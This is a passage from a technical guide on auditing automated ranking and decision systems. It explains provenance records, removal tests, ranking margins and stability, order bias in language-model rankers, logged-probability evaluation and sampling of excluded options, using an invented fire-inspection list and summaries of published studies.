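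Next the auditor has to decide what "without" means. In the fire example, blanking the violation count would trigger the rule against missing data and remove the building from the list, however little the count contributed to its score. The test would then measure the effect of the filter rather than the count's contribution. The auditor should instead substitute a neutral value, such as zero violations, and change nothing else.

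Suppose the score of Building 132 then falls from 0.81 to 0.78 and the building stays first. When the auditor replaces its age with the typical age of a building in the register, the score falls to 0.40 and the building drops off the list. On this evidence, the building was listed because of its age, and the sentence about repeated violations misled the officer. The auditor should record the changes in both score and position, since a small change in score near the cut-off can move a building on or off the list.

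### Decision2Care

Bao and colleagues have used removal on a larger scale. Their system, Decision2Care, chooses tests for emergency patients, reads the results and settles on a diagnosis, all without generating text. At each step, a decision model receives the patient's current record and a multiple-choice or yes-or-no question, and returns a probability for each answer. A separate program then applies fixed rules, such as taking the most probable action or ordering a test when its probability reaches 0.5. The log holds the question, the patient record at that moment, all the probabilities and the rule.

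The researchers ran Decision2Care on records of 546 emergency admissions to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, covering 12 diseases. Its mean accuracy over five runs was 86.5%. MIRA-v2, an agent built on language models, reached 86.1%, 89.9% and 91.7% with three different models. When the researchers scored each case by the majority of its five runs, Decision2Care did significantly worse than the two stronger versions of MIRA-v2. More than half of that gap came from cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder.

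Decision2Care read the patient's history directly, and in 164 cases that history included information about the patient's time in the emergency department. MIRA-v2 had to get the history by questioning a simulated patient, whose instructions restricted what it could say about that time.

Decision2Care is much faster, with a median of 2.2 seconds per patient compared with more than 90 seconds, which makes repeated removal tests practical. Running it on all 546 cases cost $1.31 at list prices, while a single run of MIRA-v2 cost between $20.50 and $79.70.

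In one case, a patient had recently had their gallbladder removed, and the history mentioned cholecystitis as the reason. From the history alone, the system put cholecystitis at 0.89 and pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung, at 0.05. Pulmonary embolism, the correct diagnosis, rose to 0.45 after an abdominal CT scan and to 0.96 after a chest CT. The researchers obtained these figures afterwards by running a new question on each saved state of the record. A reviewer with such a log can do the same with questions that nobody thought of at the time.

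For the removal tests, the researchers took each patient's final record, left out one kind of evidence and repeated the diagnosis. They counted only patients who had that evidence.

| Evidence removed | Patients who had it | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| CT reports | 303 | −24.4 |
| Ultrasound reports | 146 | −16.4 |
| Lipase and amylase | 152 | −9.9 |
| Lipase and amylase, pancreatitis only | 37 | −54.1 |

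Lipase and amylase are enzymes that doctors measure to diagnose pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas. The 54-point drop equals 20 fewer correct diagnoses among 37 patients. Removing any other source left accuracy in those patients unchanged. Across all the diseases, leaving out the routine blood tests, the physical examination or the vital signs changed accuracy by no more than 1.3 points. The system was therefore relying on the test that the guideline names, as a reviewing doctor would hope.

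The researchers also investigated the system's confident mistakes. After each diagnosis, they asked for the probability that it was right, and sent every case below 0.70 for review. In one run, 269 cases passed this threshold, and four of them were wrong. In each of the four, confidence had jumped at a single imaging report, from a range of 0.23–0.47 to a range of 0.72–0.85. When the researchers left out the reports from that type of scan, three of the four diagnoses were correct.

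The fourth patient had pancreatitis. The ultrasound report called the findings "compatible with acute cholecystitis", and the system adopted this as its diagnosis without ordering pancreatic enzyme tests. Adding the patient's lipase result did not change the diagnosis, but it lowered the system's confidence to 0.62, low enough to send the case to a clinician.

There were only four cases, and the researchers chose which scan to remove by looking for the largest jump in confidence, so it is unsurprising that they traced each error to a single report. One of the errors is also debatable. The system diagnosed bleeding in the abdomen, which the scan had described the day after an operation, while the hospital had recorded the cholecystitis that led to the operation.

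The study is retrospective, and its diagnostic tests all use one hospital's records. The log covers only options on the system's menus, so it can't reveal a diagnosis missing from them. The researchers treated confidence as a way to rank cases and did not establish whether it was calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the diagnosis is right.

In a separate exercise on predicting deaths, three intensive care clinicians reviewed 72 cases. They saw parts of the record, namely the system's sequence of retrievals and its probabilities. The system had read a median of 54% of the available records, and in 196 of 216 reviews the clinicians found that it had missed nothing essential. Nobody tested whether clinicians treating real patients would use such a record or whether it would improve their decisions.

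In that exercise, a formatting error meant that 11 laboratory results in eight cases reached the system without their numerical values. A log that noted only "result retrieved" would have been correct but misleading, because the model had no values to use. The record needs to include the text or number exactly as the model received it.

### When removal misleads

A removal test can miss a source's influence when another source contains the same fact. Suppose the register also contains a compliance flag from a property data company, which sets it using the buildings department's reports. The flag was still there when the auditor set Building 132's violation count to zero, so the score fell only to 0.78. Removing the flag alone would have a similarly small effect. When the auditor neutralises both, the score falls to 0.66. The violations therefore affected the score more than either single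 removal showed, though still less than the building's age did.

The same caution applies to the small effects in Decision2Care. Removing the physical examination hardly changed accuracy, but the history or an imaging report may have described the same symptoms. The result shows that the system could do without the examination when it had everything else.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. With 12 values for each building, there are 66 pairs and 4,095 possible sets to remove. A provenance record reduces the work because the auditor can group values by original source and remove each group together. Grouping by source catches the flag and the violation count, but not two independent observers who report the same fact, such as a fire crew and a buildings inspector who both saw a blocked exit. The auditor should therefore also try removing values that describe the same thing.

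The opposite problem arises when two facts affect a score only in combination. If a building scores highly because it is both old and used for storing chemicals, removing either fact lowers the score by the full amount the combination added. An auditor who adds the two effects together will count the same points twice.

It also matters when the auditor removes the source. Bao and colleagues removed evidence from finished patient records, so the system could not order another test in its place. Those results show what the final diagnosis depended on. To find out what the system would have done without the evidence, the auditor has to rerun it from the beginning. Bao and colleagues did this in a separate set of runs without the patient's history, and accuracy fell from 86.5% to 59.4%.

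### Stale, circular and duplicated sources

A good provenance record makes it easy to recognise three common faults that are hard to see in the data. The table gives an invented example of each from the fire register.

| Fault | What the record holds | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Stale | Sprinklers working. Retrieved today at 05:00, established 31 months ago | The gap between the two dates |
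| Circular | Inspector's note: "repeated violations". Derived from a sentence in recommendation record FS-1012, made 30 days earlier | The chain leads back to the system's own output |
| Duplicated | Violation count from the buildings department and compliance flag from a data company. Both derived from the same department report | Two sources with one origin |

A date gap is a fault only if the fact could have changed in the meantime. A building's year of construction doesn't change, but its sprinklers may stop working and its occupants may move. The service should set a maximum age for each field and have the system mark any value that is older. Press reports of outdated intelligence before the Minab strike describe the same weakness, with far graver consequences.

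Circular sources develop when people reuse what a system wrote. For example, an inspector copies the language model's sentence into a note, the register imports the note, and a month later the system treats it as new evidence about the building. A program can detect this by tracing how each value was derived and flagging any value that leads back to an earlier recommendation. However, the inspector will probably paste the sentence without recording where it came from, in which case the check will fail. HL7's tag for individual elements would help, provided that it stays attached to the text when someone copies it. The service can also check new notes for wording identical to its stored sentences.

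Duplicated sources can make weak evidence look strong, because an officer who sees the same finding from two suppliers will reasonably take the second as confirmation of the first. ICD 206 strongly encourages analysts to add a short statement about the sources as a whole, including which ones meaningfully corroborate or conflict with one another. For Building 132, the statement could read "Violations: one report, 11 weeks old, received through two suppliers."

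## Recording how the options were ordered

Even with a source for every fact in the register, an auditor has to find out why the system ranked one building above another. The fire service's risk model gives each building three values between 0 and 1, for hazard, occupancy and time since the last inspection. The hazard value combines the building's age, its violations and other facts about its condition. The model multiplies hazard by 0.5, occupancy by 0.3 and time since inspection by 0.2, then adds the results. The service sorts the buildings by this total, but other steps can affect the final order.

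### What fixes an order

The table lists what can move a building up or down, with the entries for the morning in the example.

| What affects the order | What the record needs | Entry in FS-1042 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Every option's score and its components, unrounded | 300 scores with three components each |
| Weights | The weights, who chose them and when | 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, from risk model 3.2 |
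| Tie-breaks | The rule for equal scores | Lower building number first |
| Later re-ranking | The order before and after | None |
| Policy or commercial rules | Each rule that moved an option, and who asked for it | None |
| Randomisation | Each option's chance of selection, and the seed that lets an auditor repeat the draw | None |
| Screen position | Where each option appeared | One column, rank 1 at the top |

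The rows marked "none" are worth keeping. If the record has no row for commercial rules, an auditor can't tell whether there were no such rules or nobody wrote them down.

Tie-breaks rarely matter when scores have many decimal places, but they can matter a great deal when scores are coarse. Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 score documents for relevance, and nearly half of the pairs tied. A second model then answered questions from the five highest-scoring documents. Shuffling the documents changed the answer in 20.0% of comparisons when tied documents stayed in their order of arrival, as they do in an ordinary sort, and in 9.4% when the tie-break ignored that order.

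The fire service's tie-break always favours the same buildings, even though it doesn't depend on the order of arrival. For example, Building 12 will be ranked above Building 380 whenever the two tie.

### The margin at the cut-off

If the record shows only that the fifth building scored 0.630, an auditor can't tell how close the sixth came. The fifth was a clear choice if the sixth scored 0.450, but the two were almost interchangeable if the sixth scored 0.629.

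In the example, the gap was very small:

| | Hazard | Occupancy | Time since inspection | Score with weights 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | Score with weights 0.45, 0.35, 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 5 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.630 | 0.615 |
| Rank 6 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.628 | 0.623 |

Moving 0.05 of the weight from hazard to occupancy swaps the order of the two buildings. A fire service could defend either set of weights, so which building the inspectors visited fifth depended on somebody's judgement when setting up the model.

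The components show where the margin came from. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the two buildings' values for component i, and wᵢ is its weight, the margin is

m = Σ wᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ) = 0.5 × 0.10 − 0.3 × 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.002

The fifth building gained 0.050 from its higher hazard value and lost 0.048 on the other two components.

A program can use the same numbers to find the smallest change to one building's value that would reverse the order, by dividing the margin by that value's weight. The two buildings would tie if the fifth building's hazard value fell by 0.002/0.5 = 0.004, or if the sixth building's value for time since inspection rose by 0.002/0.2 = 0.01. If the scale for time since inspection runs from 0 to 1 over ten years, 0.01 is about five weeks, so a wrong date in the register could have decided which building the inspectors visited.

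The record also needs unrounded values. A hazard value stored as 0.80 could be anything from 0.795 to 0.805, so rounding can hide a difference larger than the 0.004 that separates the two buildings. An auditor who recalculates the scores from rounded values may therefore get the wrong order.

For a shift of weight from component i to component j, the calculation is

s = m / [(aᵢ − bᵢ) − (aⱼ − bⱼ)]

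The two buildings tie when 0.002/(0.10 + 0.10) = 0.01 of weight moves from hazard to occupancy. With weights of 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20, both score 0.627, and any further shift puts the sixth building ahead. The record could read: "Margin at cut-off 0.002. Reversed by moving more than 0.01 of weight from hazard to occupancy, or by a fall of more than 0.004 in the hazard value at rank 5." The program should repeat the calculation for every building near the cut-off, because a change in the weights could lift the seventh or eighth building past both.

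Researchers study this problem as the stability of a ranking. Asudeh, Jagadish and colleagues (2018), in *On Obtaining Stable Rankings*, call a ranking stable if slight changes to the weights do not change it, and they provide ways to test either the whole order or only the top few items. *A Nutritional Label for Rankings* (2018) proposes printing a stability figure beside a published ranking. In its example, the figure is the slope of a line through the scores, and a shallow slope means that neighbouring items have similar scores. Because the slope averages over many items, it can be steep even when the gap in scores at the cut-off is tiny.

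*The General Stability of Ranking* (Chen and Jagadish, 2026) starts from the share of acceptable weights that would produce the same ranking. To apply a simplified version to the two buildings, suppose the head of fire prevention would accept any hazard weight from 0.45 to 0.55, with the hazard and occupancy weights always adding up to 0.80. The fifth building stays ahead whenever the hazard weight is above 0.49, which is true for 60% of the acceptable range.

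Counting only exact matches can make a ranking look more fragile than it is. In one of Chen and Jagadish's examples, six job candidates keep their exact order only within a narrow range of weights, but just outside that range, the only changes are swaps lower down the list. Their measure can therefore give partial credit to similar rankings, or count only changes to the group at the top. If inspectors visit all five buildings on the list, the service should measure whether the same five stay on it. Chen and Jagadish add that stability is no evidence that a ranking is right for its purpose. For example, a list could stay the same under every acceptable set of weights and still omit Building 217.

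Components are especially informative when some of them count against an option. *TRUST-ESD* (Qiu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) outlines an audit record for business decisions that holds the candidate strategies and their scores. Each score has components for expected benefit, uncertainty, risk and compliance, with uncertainty and risk subtracted. A promising but risky strategy can therefore get the same score as a modest but safe one, and only the components show the difference.

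### What a record of the alternatives adds

*Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) compares the records kept by its prototype, also called Brain API, with the log of an admission controller, which doesn't keep alternatives. The prototype chooses among several ways of carrying out a request and stores all the candidates, the reasons for rejecting some of them, and the grounds for its choice. An admission controller is a program that checks one proposed change to a computer system against a set of rules and admits or rejects it.

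Chernov tried to answer six questions about ten decisions, using the Brain API record and the admission log. Both records showed whether the system admitted the request and why it rejected an option. Only the Brain API record showed which option served the request, what else was under consideration, whether an acceptable alternative existed, and whether an auditor could derive the decision again.

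Chernov wrote both the system and the questions, and several of the questions concern alternatives, which an admission controller never receives. The result therefore follows largely from the design of the two systems. This objection applies less to the question about deriving the decision again, because a program tested it by selecting the top-ranked acceptable candidate from each record. The program got the original choice all ten times.

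Even that test shows little about ranking. Each decision offered two candidates, only one of which complied with the rules, so the filter left nothing to rank. Chernov states that the evaluation did not cover the ranking stage. For a fire service, the comparison supports keeping the other 295 scored buildings in the record, but it doesn't show whether an auditor could use their scores to explain why one building ranked fifth and another sixth.

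### What online platforms have to disclose

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. Platforms must identify the most significant criteria, give the reasons for their relative importance, and describe any options users have for changing the main parameters. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

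These duties would not cover a fire service's inspection list, but the example shows what such a disclosure leaves out. The service could truthfully publish that hazard counts most, because a serious hazard matters most to public safety, followed by occupancy and then time since inspection. That statement fits weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 as well as weights of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, although the two sets put different buildings in fifth place. The disclosure helps people object to the criteria, but an auditor of one morning's list also needs the exact weights and the scores.

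### Language models as rankers

The fire service's formula scores each building separately, so the order of the buildings in the input doesn't affect their scores. A language model that reads a list of options and ranks them will often rank them differently if the list is reordered.

*Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2025) sets out a simple test. The tester sends the model the same options several times, shuffles them before each run, and compares every pair of resulting rankings using Kendall's tau:

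τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs)

Two identical rankings have a tau of 1, two unrelated rankings have a tau of about 0, and a ranking and its exact reverse have a tau of −1. The average tau across all the runs shows how much the ranking depends on the input order.

Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, ran this test on three small language models, using lists of 25 films or books in 20 different orders. They set up the models so that identical input always produced identical output, so any change came from the shuffling. Average tau ranged from 0.58 to 0.70. A list of 25 has 300 pairs, so a model's rankings of two shuffles of the same list had 45 to 63 pairs in opposite orders on average.

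Bito and colleagues also found that a ranker can become better at placing relevant items near the top while becoming less consistent. One correction method put relevant items in the top five more often than any other method they tried, but its average tau was below 0.13. An organisation that checks only the quality of its recommendations would miss this inconsistency.

Repeating a request with the options in the same order does not show whether their order affects the result. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) describes tests of Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option it receives. Sending 493 comparisons a second time, unchanged, produced the same winner in 98.6% of cases. Swapping the order of the two options changed the winner in about 9% of pairs. In one of the two studies that compared both orders, Jev favoured the second option, although its supplier, TypeSafe, reports that it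 favours the first. A correction based on TypeSafe's description would have made the results worse.

The effect can be larger on long lists. In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) tested Jev and nine similar models, and all ten were sensitive to order. They compared each model's average accuracy with its worst-case accuracy, which counts an answer only if the model gets it right in every order tested. On one set of customer requests, OpenAI's Decisions API kept 97.8% of its average accuracy in the worst case with four options, and 44.2% with 151.

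This contrast partly reflects the method. The researchers tested as many orders as there were options, so a model had four chances to fail on a short list and 151 on the long one. But 151 is a tiny fraction of the possible orders, so the true worst case is at least as bad as the reported one.

An average over the whole list may not describe what happens at the cut-off. When Frohmann and colleagues applied a fixed score threshold to GPT-5.4's results, an average of 70.7% of the documents that passed under either of two shuffles passed under both. For five models that the researchers trained themselves, this overlap ranged from 66% to 84%, although the models were almost equal in ranking quality.

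Some variation remains even when the input doesn't change. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) describes repeated runs in which language models with fixed versions ranked ten other models. Average tau between runs ranged from 0.90 to 0.98 across the ranking models, and the lowest value for any pair of runs was 0.69. One ranker produced the same top five in all ten runs and swapped only a nearly tied pair lower down in four of them. Another, Anthropic's Haiku, had a near tie between fifth and sixth place, and its top five changed between runs. The margin at the cut-off therefore matters as much for language models as for formulas.

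Some evidence points to a smaller effect. *Towards end-to-end LLM-based censoring-aware survival analysis* (2026) compared shuffled with partly fixed input when language models ranked patients by risk. The C-index, roughly the share of patient pairs that the model puts in the right order, changed by less than 0.004 on average in each of four comparisons. Three of the four confidence intervals extended beyond 0.01, the study's limit for a negligible difference, so the result is less certain than the averages suggest. Individual patients can also change places while the C-index stays stable, as long as the gains and losses balance.

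The effect of option order varies widely between models. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first option's win rate was from 0.5 when models compared pairs of answers in both orders. The difference was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. A service that moves to a cheaper model from the same supplier should therefore repeat its tests.

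Comparing two options at a time avoids long lists but creates another problem. A model may put A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, counted such circles when three small models compared people who needed housing or emergency treatment. If a model compares every pair among n options, and option i wins sᵢ times, the number of circles is

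T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2

Suppose five buildings win 4, 2, 2, 2 and 0 comparisons. They form 10 groups of three, and the sum on the right is 6 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 9, so there is 10 − 9 = 1 circle. Five options can produce at most five circles, so the coefficient of consistency, which runs from 0 to 1, is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

Pokharel and colleagues found that this coefficient and the agreement between runs can rank models differently. In all four sets of records, Llama had the fewest circles and Qwen had the best agreement between runs, but Qwen also had the most circles in three of the sets. A ranking can therefore be much the same on each run even when many of the comparisons behind it contradict each other. A person's place in the queue may depend on how the method that combines the comparisons resolves each circle. Neither measure would detect a model that is consistently unfair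 to one group.

If the fire service used a language model to rank buildings, the record would need to include the full wording of the prompt and the exact order in which it listed the buildings. Frohmann and colleagues found that even when the order stayed the same, scores varied with the phrasing of the prompt and with which other candidates were in it. If the system splits a long list into batches, the record should show which buildings were in each batch.

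The service could also run the shuffle test on one morning's stored data, sending the same buildings in 20 random orders and counting how often each reaches the top five. A building's place is secure if it makes the top five in all 20 runs, but depends partly on the input order if it does so in only 11.

The service can also make the ranking depend less on the order in which the model receives the buildings, by having the model score each building separately or by combining the results of several shuffles. Bito and colleagues raised average tau to between 0.76 and 0.83 by asking for the best option, removing it, reshuffling the rest and asking again. This takes 25 successive requests for a list of 25. Liu and colleagues changed the model so that it processes each option as a separate branch and the order cannot affect the result. Applying this change to an existing model lowered accuracy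 by 1.1 percentage points, but training a model that way from the start did not reduce accuracy.

### How position affects people

People also respond to the order of a list. The National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, emails subscribers a weekly list of new papers. For years, the order was close to random. *It's Good to Be First* (Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues, 2017) found that readers were about 30% more likely to view, download and cite the paper at the top. Many of these readers were professional economists, so expertise doesn't remove the effect.

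People may choose options near the top of a list partly because they trust the system that ordered it. For *In Google We Trust* (2007), Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues tracked students' eye movements as they used search results, and secretly reversed the order of some of them. The students still tended to choose links near the top, even when the descriptions beside them were less relevant.

Position may mainly affect what people look at. Ursu (2018), in *The Power of Rankings*, studied visitors to the travel site Expedia who saw hotels in random order. A higher position made people more likely to click on a hotel but didn't affect whether they booked it once they had clicked.

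None of these people were duty officers, and a building's position in the list can have little effect if the officer sends inspectors to all five. An effect is more plausible when there is time for only three visits. If the officer then picks the top three every day out of habit, the record will show perfect agreement with the ranking, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the officer had endorsed it. The service could test for a position effect by occasionally swapping two nearly tied buildings and recording the swap.

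### Logged selection probabilities

A service that always shows only its top five options collects no data on what inspectors would have found at rank 8. It can collect that data by choosing part of the list at random and logging the probability of each choice.

Suppose that for 100 days the service keeps the first four places as they are and fills the fifth by an even draw from ranks 5 to 14. Each of those ten ranks then has a probability of 0.1. The draw picks the building at rank 8 on 10 of the days, and inspectors find a hazard on 3 of them. To estimate what would have happened if the service had always shown rank 8 in the fifth place, an analyst divides each result by the probability of having seen it:

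V = (1/n) Σ rᵢ/pᵢ = 3/(100 × 0.1) = 0.3 hazards per day

The sum covers the days when the draw picked rank 8. For each of those days, rᵢ is 1 if inspectors found a hazard and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the logged probability. The total number of days, n, is 100. This method, called inverse-propensity estimation, gives the same answer here as dividing 3 by 10, but the two can differ when the probabilities change from day to day. A hazard would count five times if rank 8 had a probability of 0.2 that day, and twenty times if it had a probability of 0.05.

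With so few draws, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.17, so the true rate could plausibly be close to zero or above 0.6. *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) explains that small probabilities increase this error because each result then carries a very large weight.

One of the method's assumptions is that every option under study had some chance of being selected. Designers can ensure this by keeping all the probabilities above a minimum, as *Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (2017) suggests. In the example, the data contain nothing about the building at rank 15 or about Building 217, which never had a rank. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the standard formula treats such options as if they had produced nothing, so it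 underestimates any policy that would select them.

The logged probability must also match the actual chance of an inspection. If the officer rejects drawn buildings that look safe, that chance is no longer 0.1, and the estimate for rank 8 will be wrong unless the log includes those rejections.

Adding up results place by place, as the example does, also assumes that the buildings on a list don't affect each other's results. This fails if a long inspection at the first building leaves no time for the fifth. Finally, the 100 days must resemble the days when the service uses the estimate. A policy of always visiting rank 8 would gradually change which buildings remain on the list, because inspecting a building removes it for 24 months.

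Tanaka and colleagues propose a method for systems that never randomise. It relies on natural variation in what users click, and needs an estimate of how likely people were to click on each option. It doesn't work for a building that never appeared on the screen.

Randomising raises an ethical problem. In the example, the building at rank 5 loses its place on nine days out of ten to one that the model scored lower, and a fire there could injure people who never agreed to take part in an experiment. The draw is easiest to defend when the service has no good reason to believe that one building is more dangerous than another. A gap of 0.002 between ranks 5 and 6 gives it little reason to believe that about those two buildings. If rank 14 scored far below rank 5, drawing it would mean passing over a building that the service believed to be more dangerous.

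But if the service always follows the ranking, a hazard that the model consistently scores too low will stay hidden. The service can reduce the conflict by limiting the draw to buildings within a small margin of the cut-off, or by adding a sixth visit chosen at random, which takes up an inspector's time but doesn't displace another building. Either way, the head of fire prevention should approve the draw in advance, and the screen should mark the drawn building so that the officer doesn't mistake it for one selected by the ranking.

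## Recording what was left out

The ranking record explains the order of 300 buildings. It doesn't cover the 100 that never received a score, or any building missing from the register. A system can lose an option or a fact at six points, and its own log covers only some of those points.

### Where options get lost

| Type of omission | In the fire example | Can the system log it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never in the data | A workshop that opened last month and is not on the register | No. Someone has to compare the register with another list |
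| Never generated or retrieved | A language model suggests ways to make a derelict mill safer, but not cutting off the power | Partly. A search program can log its threshold and the near misses. A language model can't log an idea that it never produced |
| Removed by a rule | 40 buildings with missing data and 60 inspected within the past 24 months | Yes |
| Below the cut-off | 295 buildings that scored too low for the top five | Yes |
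| Dropped in a summary | The sentence beside a building leaves out a blocked exit | Partly. It can store the facts and the sentence, but a person or another program has to compare them |
| Withheld by the model | An instruction to protect residents' privacy leads the model to leave out a tenant who can't use the stairs | Only if the model refuses openly or a filter blocks its output |

An auditor can't tell from the output whether a language model never produced an item or withheld it, because the text is the same either way. If an instruction caused the omission, it will be in the stored prompt. Otherwise, the auditor can ask the model about the missing item in several wordings. A correct answer shows that the model could have supplied the information, but not why it was absent.

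Losses at successive stages compound. In a lawsuit, each side has to search its files for documents that the other side is entitled to see. It may use a keyword search, then a machine-learning model, then human reviewers. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, calculate that if each stage finds 70% of the relevant documents that reach it, the whole process finds only 34%. An auditor who tested only one stage would get 70%, about twice the true figure.

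### A reason code for every exclusion

The record needs the total number of candidates and a reason code for each one the system excluded. The total is the denominator for every rate an auditor might calculate. For example, forty buildings with missing data are a serious gap in a register of 400 but a minor one in a register of 40,000.

Every morning, before it issues the list, the system can also check that the groups add up to the total. For record FS-1042, they add up to 40 + 60 + 295 + 5 = 400. A sum of 399 would mean that a building had been dropped without a recorded reason, perhaps because the program failed on its row. The system can also compare the counts with those of earlier days. A jump from 40 buildings with missing data to 90 probably means that a supplier's data has stopped arriving.

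Codes should be specific enough to act on. "Missing data" covers both a blank year of construction and a blank occupancy figure, which different people would have to fix, so the code should name the field. The list also needs "processing error" and "other", and staff should investigate if "other" starts being used more often.

More than one rule can apply to the same building. Some of the 40 buildings with missing data may also have been inspected within the past 24 months. If the program stops at the first rule that applies, the service might fill in the missing values and then find that some of the buildings still don't appear. The program should test every rule on every building, log each one that applies and mark the one that removed the building.

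A reason code identifies the rule that removed a building, but not why the building met the rule's condition. The code for Building 217 would show which field was blank, but the after-action review would have to establish why it was blank.

### Keeping the list of exclusions affordable

The fire service can keep a full row for each of the 400 buildings, but an online shop that filters ten million products for each request can't. Even if the shop stored only a number and a code for each product, using ten bytes, the list would take up 100 megabytes per request.

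Counting the exclusions under each code is the substitute that needs the least storage. The counts take up a few hundred bytes and are enough for the daily checks, but they don't record what happened to any particular product.

A hash of the whole list, computed with a common method, adds 32 bytes. The program sorts the product numbers and their codes, computes one hash from the result and discards the list. If the shop has kept the dated data and the rules, an auditor can rebuild the list by running the filters again, then hash it. A match shows that the system produced the same list at the time. Without the data and rules, the hash is of little use unless someone else kept a copy of the list.

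The shop can also keep full details for a random sample of exclusions under each code. Such a sample is a good way to estimate how often a rule removes something it shouldn't, but it rarely helps with a question about one item. A sample of 1,000 from ten million exclusions has a 1 in 10,000 chance of including a given product. Keeping only the near misses, as Taobao's engineers did, doesn't help with items that a rule removed before scoring. An organisation that expects questions about particular people or buildings therefore needs the full list or the means to rebuild it.

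### The elusion test

Reason codes show which buildings the system left out and why, but not whether any of them belonged on the list. Lawyers have a similar problem with the documents a search discards. In a 1985 study by Blair and Maron, lawyers searched about 40,000 documents about a train accident and believed they had found more than 75% of the relevant ones, but they had found about 20%. They missed documents partly because the railway's side had called the accident "the unfortunate incident".

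The share of relevant documents that a search finds is its recall. To measure it directly, reviewers have to read documents at random until they have come across a large number of relevant ones, which is slow when few documents are relevant. Roitblat (2007), in *Search and Information Retrieval Science*, proposed sampling the discarded documents instead. He called the measure elusion:

elusion = relevant items among those discarded / all items discarded

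Roitblat mainly uses it as a pass-or-fail test, borrowed from quality control in factories. The searchers choose the highest rate p that they would tolerate, and the risk α that they will accept of passing a search with a higher rate. They then draw a random sample of discarded documents. If the true rate is p, the chance that n documents include no relevant one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to α gives the sample size:

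n = log α / log(1 − p)

To be 98% confident that no more than 2% of the discarded documents are relevant, reviewers have to read a sample of 194 (log 0.02/log 0.98, rounded up) and find none that are relevant. If they find even one, the searchers revise the search and draw a new sample. A limit of 0.1% would require a sample of 3,911.

The sample size doesn't depend on the size of the collection, which makes the test attractive for millions of documents. It makes less sense for a group of 60 buildings, where a sample of 194 would be larger than the group. The fire service is better off estimating the rate in each group.

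### Testing each group of excluded buildings

Grossman and Cormack recommend taking a separate sample of the documents lost at each stage. The fire service's reason codes already group the excluded buildings this way. Inspectors could visit 20 randomly chosen buildings from each group and check for the hazards on a written list.

| Reason for exclusion | Buildings | Hazardous in sample of 20 | Estimated rate | Estimated hazardous buildings | 95% interval |
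|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data | 40 | 4 | 20% | 8 | 4 to 14 buildings (10% to 35%) |
| 24-month rule | 60 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 to 8 buildings (0% to 13%) |
| Below the cut-off | 295 | 1 | 5% | About 15 | 1 to 71 buildings (0.3% to 24%) |

These intervals take into account that inspectors visited a large part of the two smaller groups. An ordinary binomial calculator, which treats each group as infinitely large, would give a range of 2 to 17 buildings for the missing-data group, even though inspectors have already found four there.

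The intervals are very wide. The group below the cut-off could contain anywhere from 1 to 71 hazardous buildings. The sample for the 24-month rule contained none, but the group it was drawn from could still contain up to eight. The difference between the 20% and 5% rates is also uncertain, because samples at least this uneven would turn up about one time in three if the two groups had the same rate. Inspecting 80 more of the 295 buildings below the cut-off, for a total of 100, and finding five hazards overall would narrow that group's interval to between 7 and 29 buildings.

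If the estimates are roughly right, the pattern has a plausible explanation. The model assessed the 295 buildings below the cut-off, and most of them scored low because they have few signs of danger. Inspectors visited another 60 buildings within the past two years and could have ordered repairs. The 40 buildings with missing data have had neither check, and their data may be missing for a reason connected with danger, such as an owner who never answers letters.

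At a rate of 20%, the 40 buildings with missing data would include about 8 hazardous ones. At 5%, the 295 buildings below the cut-off would include about 15. An inspector with a free afternoon should start with the missing-data group, where each visit is about four times as likely to find a hazard. But if the service dealt only with that group, about 15 of the estimated 23 hazardous buildings would remain, because the group below the cut-off is so much larger.

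The service should estimate the number of hazardous buildings in each group separately and add up the estimates, which gives 23 of the 395 buildings, or 5.8%. Pooling the three samples would give five hazards in 60 visits, or 8.3%, which would suggest 33 hazardous buildings. That is too high because a third of the visits went to a group containing only a tenth of the buildings.

### What a low elusion rate can hide

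Grossman and Cormack show why a low elusion rate means little by itself. If 1% of a collection is relevant, a search that finds nothing has an elusion rate of only 1%. They recommend converting the rate into a number of missed items and comparing it with the number found. With an elusion rate of 5.8%, even if all five buildings on the fire service's list were hazardous, the list would contain only 5 of about 28 hazardous buildings, or 18%.

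A low share doesn't prove that the system made a mistake here, because the inspectors can visit only five buildings a day, whereas a party to a lawsuit can hand over every relevant document it finds. A hazard in a building below the cut-off is evidence of an error only if it is worse than those in the buildings that made the list. A hazard in the missing-data group is different, because the system removed that building without comparing it with any other.

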